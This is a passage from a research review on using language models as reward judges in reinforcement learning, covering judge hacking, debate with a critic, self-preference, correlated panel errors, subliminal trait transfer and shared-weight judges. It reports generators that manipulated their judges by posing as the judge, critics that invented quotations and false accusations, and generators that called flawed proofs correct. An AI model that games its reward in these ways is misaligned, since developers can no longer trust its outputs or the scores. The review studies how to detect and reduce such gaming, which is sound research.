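The Qwen judge was the hardest to fool, even though it came from the generator's own family. One would expect the reverse if a shared family were the main danger. But the Qwen judge was also the best of the three at the start. Wang measured this by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The AUC was 0.885 for Qwen, 0.842 for Llama and 0.829 for OLMo. Over all 12 pairings, judges with a higher initial AUC tended to have a lower fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14), and within each family the larger judge did better. Initial skill doesn't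 fully explain the results, since Qwen2.5-3B started with almost the same AUC as the Llama judge and ended with a fooled fraction of 0.82.

Another possible explanation is the gap in ability between judge and generator, which Wang tested by comparing two pairings. The smaller generator with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a wider gap than the larger generator with the 7-billion-parameter one. If the gap were the explanation, the smaller generator should have taken at least as long to fool its judge, but it got halfway there about 3.5 times sooner. This counts against the gap explanation, though across the 12 pairings Wang could not statistically separate the gap from the judge's own skill. Only one judge was smaller than its generator, and it solved the problems about as well as its generator.

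Both generators were Qwen models, so the 12 pairings also can't show whether the Qwen judge did well because it shared their model family or in spite of it. Testing this would require training a Llama or OLMo generator against the same judges. The runs cover only one task, with two to four repetitions per pairing.

Different weights made some difference when Wang tested Llama-3.2-3B, which had taken no part in the original runs, on wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen2.5 judges. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge hardly fooled the Llama judge. Those that had fooled the two larger ones carried over in part, with fooled fractions of 0.07 to 0.36, though the upper figures include some correct answers that Wang's scoring program misread. Transfer was weaker than in Zhou's experiment, where every outside judge accepted more wrong answers. A second model can catch some of the wrong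 answers that the first one accepts, at least as long as nobody trains the generator against it too.

### Adding a critic instead of changing the judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) kept the same frozen judge and added another role. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on a model's verdicts. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model judged a stronger one.

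In the baseline, the generator wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The generator soon found ways to manipulate the judge, and reward rose while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the generator's solutions contained remarks in which it posed as the judge or as another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

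The debate version added a critic (unrelated to the network of that name in PPO), and worked like this:

1. The generator writes a solution. Its private reasoning stays hidden.
2. The critic reads the question and the solution, then writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. If a share $r$ of the votes goes to the solution, the generator earns $r$ and the critic earns $1-r$.

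The generator and critic were the same model with different prompts. Every training step updated the shared weights from both roles, which trained the model both to write solutions that withstand criticism and to write criticism that discredits them.

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% in a comparison run that used the true answers as the reward. Debate therefore recovered

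$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. In absolute terms that is only about 2 points. What happened after the peak probably matters more, because the baseline declined and debate held its level for many more steps. That is worth having on tasks without an answer key, where nobody can tell when to stop.

The improvement can't have come from new weights, since the judge was the same in both versions and the critic was the generator itself. The difference was that the judge now received arguments against the solution from a participant with a reason to look for errors. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues also tried frozen critics, which did not learn alongside the generator, and these did no better than the baseline. A critic with different weights is apparently not enough if it can't adapt. The researchers suspect that the two roles may interfere with each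 other's learning, but they never trained a critic with separate weights, which would have doubled the memory needed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether sharing weights was a good choice or only a way to save memory.

The critic can hack the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour length. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance but kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded for winning.

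When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely accusing the generator of misreading the question. Adding a third turn, in which the generator answered the critique, restored much of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Debate seems to need a lot of tuning, and nobody knows yet whether its advantage holds for tasks where the truth is harder to establish than in maths.

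### Does a model favour its own text?

A judge with different weights should help most against self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above other text of equal quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews two explanations for this tendency. A model may recognise its own writing, or it may favour any text to which it assigns high probability, which usually includes its own.

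Self-preference bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers are often better than its rivals', so even an unbiased judge would prefer them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and counted a model's preference for its own answer as harmful only when that answer was worse. Stronger models favoured themselves more, but much of this preference reflected better answers. Open-ended tasks have no such check, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the usual measures on these tasks don't separate bias from quality.

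When there is no answer key, researchers often use other judges' ratings instead. *UDA* (2025) compared how models rated their own answers on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, with how other judges rated the same answers. The differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than the other judges did. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) looks for a wider bias, towards the judge's model family, using judges that never score their own text. It measures the probability the judge assigns to each response and checks how much of the family preference this familiarity explains.

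Chae and colleagues had ten models select story elements instead of writing text, so writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. Each model chose 20 elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. All ten then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one. A simple classifier could still identify the right model from its choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

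Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the rest, but this gap isn't clear evidence of self-preference, because nearly every other judge also put Kimi's selections among the best. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. With those two included, it was 0.18 points.

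In a second experiment, the researchers labelled each selection "your own selection" or "another language model", regardless of its real source. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, and the label alone moved the average score by about 0.4 points. Hiding authorship from a judge is therefore an easy precaution. The first result should be interpreted more cautiously, because an experiment without text can't detect a preference for a way of writing. Chae and colleagues also cite Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who attributed almost 90% of the self-preference they observed to judges being unsure how good the answers were.

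*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found across 20 models that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could worsen it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). In Garg's *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026), by contrast, models with different trained characters scored the same stories. Judges favoured stories from their own character or family only slightly, though a judge's character did shift its scores.

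If a training-time judge gives all of its own answers the same bonus, the bonus cancels out under GRPO, because all the candidates in a self-judging loop come from the same generator. The preference does affect training when it varies within the group, for example if the judge gives more credit to the answers it finds most familiar. Training then pushes the generator towards its own habits, whether or not they are good. An equal bonus does matter when the judge is used to compare the generator with other models.

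### How many opinions does a panel hold?

A panel of judges from several developers should reduce the influence of any one model's quirks, provided that the judges make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tests whether models make the same mistakes by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. Including correct answers would make two good models look alike merely because both are usually right. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, but on some benchmarks the actual rate was 60%.

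Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such overlap costs a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. For each item, the reference was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli recorded where each judge went wrong and computed the correlation $\phi$ between the errors of every pair of judges. A value of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items. A formula from survey statistics turns the average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ into a number of effective votes for a panel of $k$ judges:

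$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

On the first dataset, $\bar{\phi}$ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to $9 / (1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$ independent ones. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96. As $k$ grows with the addition of similar judges, the formula approaches a limit of $1/\bar{\phi}$, or about 2.6 independent judges.

| Dataset | Effective votes from nine judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Shortfall from independent voting |
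|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22 points |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14 points |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 8 points |

Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including some that used the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the shortfall.

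Panels are still useful despite these figures, because they protect against picking a bad judge when there are no correct answers to test judges against. The best single judge was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, which can't be known without correct answers. Some of the shared "errors" may also be mistakes in the reference labels, since people disagreed about many of the items. Kohli's adjustment for this explained only a small part of the MNLI shortfall, but it was fairly coarse.

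*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares a specialised decision model with language-model judges, which differ from it in more than their weights. The language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors, even when they had more room to reason. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading, unwritten grading conventions and disagreement between the human raters, but its data aren't enough to determine which apply. If the cause is an unclear grading instruction, changing the weights won't help, because every judge will receive the same instruction.

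Kohli's judges also worked on items that nobody had written to mislead them. Training makes the problem worse because the generator moves towards whatever the whole panel accepts, as happened when Zhou used a panel as the reward. Before using a panel, it makes sense to measure how much its members' errors overlap on the task, because the fact that they come from different developers is a poor guide to this.

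### What can pass through the scores

One risk does appear to depend on the judge and generator sharing a base model. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from another model through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Earlier experiments used text the other model had written. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) showed that the other model's scores alone can be enough to pass on a trait.

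Kim and Choi used Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B as generators. The judge was the generator's own base model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. The generator wrote only lists of invented syllables or of numbers, and GRPO training rewarded it according to the probability the judge assigned to each list, without showing it any text from the judge. A second run started from the same weights with a judge that preferred another animal. Kim and Choi compared the two runs after 80 steps to cancel out the changes that training causes regardless of which animal the judge prefers.

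A preference for elephants can get into the scores because it slightly alters which lists the judge finds probable. With syllables, judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, the animal affected whether they favoured larger or smaller ones. Training then raises the probability of the favoured lists. But all of a model's outputs depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one list more likely also makes many unrelated words a little more or less likely, and the word "elephant" may be among them. For a single small step, the change in the generator's preference $B$ is roughly

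$$\Delta B \propto \sum_c A(c)\,k(c)$$

where $A(c)$ is the advantage of list $c$, and $k(c)$ says how much more probable that list becomes when one nudges the weights towards the preferred animal. The trait passes on if the judge's extra points tend to fall on lists with a positive $k$.

Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of generator, judge type, list type and animal pair. Two failed a basic validity check, and 17 showed transfer after correction for the number of tests. In two combinations, they also removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges. The transfer disappeared, although the generator changed as much as before.

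The effect is small. In a typical successful cell, the paired runs differed by a factor of about 1.07 in the odds of one animal's name over the other on test items. Across all successful cells, the factor ranged from about 1.02 to 1.18. The generators' actual answers hardly changed. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 cells and found a shift in two, but neither result is convincing after correction for the number of cells.

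Judges from the other model family still showed the animal preference in their scores in 45 of 46 cells. But they gave their extra points to different lists, which did not move the generator in the same direction, and no cell met the criterion for transfer. A single negative cell is weak evidence, since most cells with the generator's own base model were negative too. Pooling all 46 cells gives better evidence, and there transfer was clearly stronger with the generator's own base model. An 8-billion-parameter judge from the generator's own family also produced no detectable transfer. Transfer therefore seems to depend more on sharing a base model than on sharing a developer or family name.

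Preferences about things other than animals can also transfer. With judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, transfer appeared at some point in 7 of 12 cells and reached the generator's answers in 4, although in 2 of them it went in the opposite direction to the judge's preference by the last step. All of these experiments used very small models and rewarded probability instead of asking the judge for a verdict on quality. An ordinary judge that marks answers right or wrong reveals much less about its preferences and might pass on less.

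Giving the judge different weights solves only part of the problem. It can remove the judge's preference for its own text, reduce the mistakes it shares with the generator and, on the evidence so far, weaken the transfer of hidden traits. It doesn't stop the generator from learning to persuade the judge. Wang's results suggest that, for that problem, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones matters more than whether it comes from another model family.

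## What is gained when the generator and the judge are one model?

If the judge has its own weights, the hardware has to hold both models during reinforcement learning, and developers have to train and maintain both. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, those parameters fill about 800 gigabytes of memory, and a separate judge of the same size would need another 800. A live judge needs no extra weights, though every verdict still takes computing time. A small separate judge would also use few resources, so sharing saves most when the task needs a judge as capable as the generator.

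Sharing weights might also produce a better judge. Solving a problem and checking a solution draw on many of the same skills, so the judge could improve along with the generator. It could also stay suited to the generator's current answers, while a judge trained on early answers may be poor at assessing later ones.

### The starting checkpoint as judge

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's preferences could replace human ones in reinforcement learning. In their standard set-up, Google's PaLM 2 Large compared each pair of answers in both orders. The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train a much smaller generator, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Human raters preferred the trained generator's summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time, against 73% for a generator trained on human preferences. On helpful dialogue,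 the figures were 63% and 64%.

The researchers then used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeller, making it the same size as the generator. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs of summaries, compared with 78.0% for the large labeller. The generator trained on its labels still beat the starting model 68% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference from the 71% achieved with the large labeller. The weaker labeller may have done so little harm because random labelling mistakes, unlike consistent ones, partly cancel out over thousands of pairs.

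In a further variant, Lee and colleagues skipped the reward model. The labeller rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the researchers averaged the ratings by the probability it gave to each:

$$s(y|x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i|y,x)$$

In one experiment on helpful dialogue, the generator and the judge started as the same checkpoint. Only the generator was then trained, and people preferred it to the starting checkpoint 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve without a more capable judge, presumably because it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap.

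People made the final comparisons, so the measured improvement doesn't depend on the labeller's ratings of its own outputs. But Lee and colleagues tested a labeller identical to the generator's starting checkpoint on only one task, and they didn't try a larger model as a direct judge there. The experiment shows that such a labeller can improve the generator, but not whether a stronger judge would have improved it more.

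People preferred the direct version's summaries to the reward-model version's 60% of the time, although the same small model supplied the preferences in both. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model lost some information from the labels and also became "stale". It had learned from the starting generator's answers, and as training changed the generator, fewer of the new answers resembled those. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

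*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) offers some evidence for keeping a critic up to date as the generator changes. Its critic trained alongside the generator and wrote feedback on the generator's attempts at a task. Second attempts improved more with this feedback than without it, and the advantage grew late in training. That fits the idea that updating the critic kept its feedback useful, but the comparison was with no feedback at all, so the generator may simply have become better at using feedback. A critic can also be kept up to date without sharing the generator's weights.

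### Why a better judge can train a worse generator

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that which model a reward model was trained from can matter more than how well it scores on a test. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. To find out whether a high score predicts good results in training, they trained 17 reward models and used each, with PPO, to train the same generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They then averaged the generator's scores on nine other tests, where its average before PPO was 54.1.

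The table shows five of the 17. In the "best of 16" test, the untrained generator wrote 16 answers and the reward model chose one. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so their scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | Generator after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT (same as the generator) | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
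| Tulu 8B RL (a later stage of the same line) | Tulu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, overtrained | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The first and last reward models had the same preference data and training settings. The Llama-based one scored five points higher on the benchmark, yet the generator hardly improved when trained with it. The generator did little better with the other two Llama-based reward models, scoring 55.8 and 56.4. Nine reward models from the Tulu line, trained on suitable prompts, all brought the generator to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. A very low benchmark score still mattered, as the generator fell to 38.0 with the worst reward model, which scored 6.1.

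The Llama-based reward models did best of all in the best-of-16 test, where the generator's weights stay fixed and the judge only has to rank answers the generator already writes. PPO changes those answers, and a benchmark of fixed answers can't measure how well the judge ranks the new ones.

Malik and colleagues establish the pattern but not its cause. They cite Razin and colleagues, who found that training also depends on how widely a reward model spreads its scores over answers to the same prompt. A judge can rank answers correctly but score them so similarly that the generator learns little. It is unknown whether this explains the Llama result.

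"Lineage" has a narrow meaning here, because sharing a base model was not enough. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Sharing a checkpoint was not enough either if the prompts didn't match. Two reward models that started from the generator's own weights but were trained only on the Skywork data brought the generator to just 57.0 and 58.5.

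The experiment used one generator and only reward models that shared its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because mixing tokenizers makes PPO harder to implement. It therefore includes no judge from a truly different family, and it tested trained reward models, not models that grade when prompted. The gap persisted when the researchers loosened the penalty that keeps the generator close to its starting point. The result complicates Wang's finding that more skilled judges are harder to fool, since here the most skilled judges were among the least useful for training. Malik and colleagues advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model, instead of using the finished reward model.

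Shared ancestry can also bias a judge. On 977 prompts, reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its relatives higher than other reward models did. Like self-preference, this bias matters mainly when a judge compares different models.

### Training one model in both roles

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, trained a single model to write and judge at the same time. Each training batch mixes three kinds of material, and GRPO uses them all:

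- **Checkable problems:** the model solves maths and programming problems, and fixed rules decide whether it is right.
- **Preference data:** the model scores several existing answers to a question, and its reward depends on how well its ranking matches a known one.
- **Open-ended instructions:** the model writes eight answers, then scores all eight in a single reply. Those scores are the rewards for the answers.

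For the preference data, the reward is Kendall's $\tau$, which counts how many pairs the model puts in the right order. If $s_i$ is the model's score for answer $i$ and $g_i$ is that answer's position in the known ranking, with higher numbers for better answers, then for $N$ answers

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big]$$

The reward is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. Three answers form three pairs, so ordering two pairs correctly and one incorrectly earns 1/3. Training left out the open-ended instructions for the first 100 steps so that the model learned to judge before its own scores were used as rewards.

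For the open-ended instructions, the comparison runs used a separate frozen judge trained on the same kind of ranking task. AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows instructions, here with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The maths score averages several tests.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate judge | AlpacaEval, one model | Maths, separate judge | Maths, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
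| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 42.2 | 44.8 | 32.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning | 39.4 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B Base | 36.8 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra reasoning training | 36.2 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 27.4 |

The single model followed instructions better in all four cases. It was clearly better at maths only in the first case, and on Qwen3 it was at best equal. Sharing weights may not explain the gains, because the single model also trained on the preference data, while the generators in the comparison runs did not. Those runs also used a frozen judge. A fairer test would train both generators on the same data and keep training the separate judge.

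A version of the combined model trained only on preferences and checkable problems also seemed to be a better judge than the dedicated one. Lu and colleagues report that it scored 85.15 on the original RewardBench, an older test for reward models, against 83.55 for the dedicated judge. This is good evidence that learning to solve problems improves judging. But this version never used its own scores as rewards, so the result is little evidence about whether judging one's own answers helps too. The same mixture of data might also improve a separate judge just as much.

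Without preference data, the judge scored 62.39, not far above the untrained model's 57.22. Practice at solving problems and scoring its own answers had not made it a good judge. In this experiment, judging skill grew with generating skill only when the model also learned from external rankings.

### Large models that judge themselves

Some developers already have very large models judge their own answers. In *Kimi K2*, an announcement of a model with a trillion parameters, Moonshot AI separates tasks whose results a program can check, such as competition programming, from those it can't, such as writing a research report. For tasks that a program can't check, the model scores its own answers against written criteria. According to *Born To Be Agentic*, a news summary of the release, the rewards for maths and code came instead from existing solutions or unit tests, which run a program and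 compare its output with the expected result.

Moonshot AI also keeps updating the critic on the model's latest answers to checkable tasks. Known results can then correct the critic as the generator changes, so its judgement is less likely to become outdated. The method is weakest when the critic has to judge a different kind of task, because a critic that learns to spot errors in code won't necessarily spot weak arguments in a research report.

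*DeepSeek-V4* describes a closer combination of the two roles. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output only a number with a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before it gives a score. The generator is also this reward model. Reinforcement learning trains the same weights both to answer and to judge against written criteria. DeepSeek says that the model's reasoning ability carries over to its judgments, that the scoring is highly robust, and that the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

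DeepSeek supports none of this with measurements. The report doesn't give the judge's accuracy or false-positive rate, and it has no run with a separate judge for comparison. DeepSeek did test the finished model with people who graded answers without knowing which model had written them. On 30 Chinese professional tasks, it did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6 in 63% of comparisons. That is useful evidence about the model but not about its judge, because any part of the training process could account for the result. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for fields such as maths and coding, then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of them.

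### Learning to check proofs before writing them

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller account of how one model learned both roles. The researchers wanted a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A proof often has no final number to check against an answer key, and even when it does, faulty reasoning can lead to the right number. The researchers found that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

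1. **Expert scores.** The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, and an existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed.
2. **The verifier.** A second DeepSeek model learned to read a problem and a proof, describe any faults and give a score $s'$. If it kept to the required format, it earned $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score.
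3. **The meta-verifier.** This reward has a loophole, because a verifier can give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Experts therefore graded the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that invented faults no longer paid. They trained the verifier on both tasks, and it learned to do either.
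4. **The generator.** It started from the verifier's weights and learned to write proofs, with the verifier's scores as its main reward.
5. **The merged checkpoint.** The researchers fine-tuned a model on selected outputs to combine both skills. The next round's verifier started from this checkpoint, and the cycle began again.

Within each round, the generator was trained with the model it had started from as its judge. Between rounds, the judge was updated with what the generator had learned, and the generator's new proofs provided harder examples for training the judge.

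Adding the meta-verifier to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also produced these quality figures, so part of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

### Why admitting an error pays

When the generator had to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made the self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof $Y$, then an analysis $Z$ with its own score $s'$. The verifier gives the proof a score $s$ and checks the analysis. The reward is

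$$R = R_{format} \times (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z)$$

$$R_Y = s, \qquad R_Z = (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{meta}$$

$R_{format}$ is 1 if the reply follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, and $R_{meta}$ is the grade for the analysis. The table gives the largest possible reward in each case, assuming the correct layout and full marks for the analysis.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Largest possible reward |
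|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that produces a hopeless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it reports that the proof is wrong, and nothing if it reports that the proof is correct. It loses the same 0.24 if it reports that a correct proof is wrong. Repairing a proof raises the reward far more than reporting its faults, so the best strategy is to look for errors, fix as many as possible and report the rest.

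The model's grade is part of the rewarded output here, as it was when Africa and Ting's models learned to give themselves full marks. But here the generator gains only if its grade matches the verifier's, so a high grade is not rewarded by itself.

This also limits how honest the generator can become, because $s$ is the verifier's score, which can be wrong. If the verifier misses a fatal error and gives the proof a 1, a generator that detects and reports the error receives at most 0.76, while one that rates the proof as perfect can receive 1. Training therefore rewards agreement with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only where the verifier is right.

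### Labels without people

As the proofs became harder, experts needed more time to score them. The researchers first used the verifier to point out possible faults for the experts to review, then automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof several times. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks that analysis several times, and it counts as valid if most checks confirm it. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score. If no analysis yields a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1. The researchers could discard unclear cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

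The method relies on the observations that repeated attempts find more errors and that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. Suppose a single analysis has a 30% chance of noticing a certain flaw. Eight independent analyses would all miss it only about 6% of the time, since $0.7^8 \approx 0.06$. But the analyses come from the same weights, so they aren't fully independent. If the model doesn't understand why a step is invalid, even a thousand attempts may not help. When every analysis misses the flaw, the proof gets a score of 1, and the next verifier learns from that label.

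Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement when checked, but they give no figure. The experts' earlier scores had shaped both the verifier and the meta-verifier, so the procedure extended human judgement to new proofs.

### Who graded the proofs

The paper's results come from two kinds of grader. DeepSeek's final verifier graded a comparison on 91 of DeepSeek's own problems, analysing each proof eight times and taking a majority vote. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of maths tested. This is weak evidence that it writes better proofs, because its generator had trained to satisfy verifiers of the same lineage and its rivals had not. The same verifier also graded an experiment in which the model improved its proofs over several attempts.

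For the competition results, the final generator both wrote and judged the proofs, without a separate judge. It wrote 64 proofs of each problem, analysed each one 64 times, and used the criticisms to write better versions for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the proof it had rated highest. By their grading, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

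The proofs that experts graded as fully solving a problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and where a proof fell short, the model had usually found the real fault. This is encouraging for a shared judge, although these contests contain only a few dozen problems at most. The paper shows that a generator and verifier that started from the same model can work on a very demanding task, but it has no run in which they started from different models, so we can't tell whether separate models would have done worse.

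## When may the generator and the training-time judge share weights?

A judge that shares the generator's weights has learned exactly what the generator has. Its verdicts can still improve the generator, but only if the model is better at recognising good answers than at writing them. Theory partly explains when that holds and how much improvement is possible, and a few experiments suggest what else a shared judge needs.

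### How much can self-judging teach?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, put a number on the difference between recognising and writing. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average quality of the answers that a generator $\pi$ writes. A verifier $g$ scores these answers, and one keeps those that score well. If $J(\pi_g)$ is the average quality of the answers that remain, the generation–verification gap is

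$$\text{gap}(\pi, g) = J(\pi_g) - J(\pi)$$

When $\pi$ and $g$ are the same model, this gap is roughly how much the model can gain from one round of training on its own verdicts. Unlike the judge–truth gap, it should be large.

If answers are simply right or wrong, the gap follows from the accuracy $p$, the false-positive rate $f$ and the false-negative rate $m$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f} - p$$

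This is positive exactly when the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. With the error rates of Zhou's 4-billion-parameter judge, it is about 7 percentage points before training and about 1 point after. Judge hacking therefore also removes most of the signal that made self-judging worthwhile.

Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers per question from models of several families and having a model check each answer once. The gap depended heavily on the task. On factual trivia, four Qwen-2 models had a gap below one point, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved only 8.8%, but filtering by its own verdicts added 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, even though checking a sudoku should be far easier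 than solving one. On maths, almost no checking method produced a gap for the smallest models.

When the generator and verifier were different models, the gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator. Sharing weights had no special advantage in this respect, and a larger separate verifier would have given the generator more to learn from.

The gap also shrinks when a model trains repeatedly on its own judgments. In Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, it fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for every size. The models' answers also became less varied, and the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct fell. Song and colleagues suspect that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, so training made them less likely to produce those answers. These models are old, and current ones surely have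 a gap on harder tasks, but the argument gives no reason to think that this gap can't close too.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how self-training can improve a model if it adds no information. They argue that a model can contain good answers that it rarely writes. The model produces text one token at a time, and finding the most probable complete answer can be extremely hard, whereas computing the probability of a given answer is easy. They use "sharpening" to mean training that shifts a model towards the answers it already scores highest. In the simplest version, the score is the answer's log-probability under the original model.

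How much sampling this takes depends on how often the original model writes its top-scoring answer $y^*$:

$$C_{cov} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{base}(y^*(x)\,|\,x)}\right]$$

If the model writes that answer once in a thousand attempts, $C_{cov}$ is 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to $C_{cov}$. Under further assumptions, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can need fewer samples.

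The two accounts predict different limits. Under the first, improvement stops when the judge can no longer tell good answers from bad ones among those the generator still writes. Under the second, the sharpening theory, training ends when the model almost always gives the answer that the original model scored highest, whether or not it is correct. This theory also assumes that the original model does the scoring throughout, so it applies to a frozen judge and guarantees nothing about a live one.

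### Training on the majority answer

The simplest way to share weights is to have no separate judging step. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each maths problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. Solutions that reached that answer earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0.

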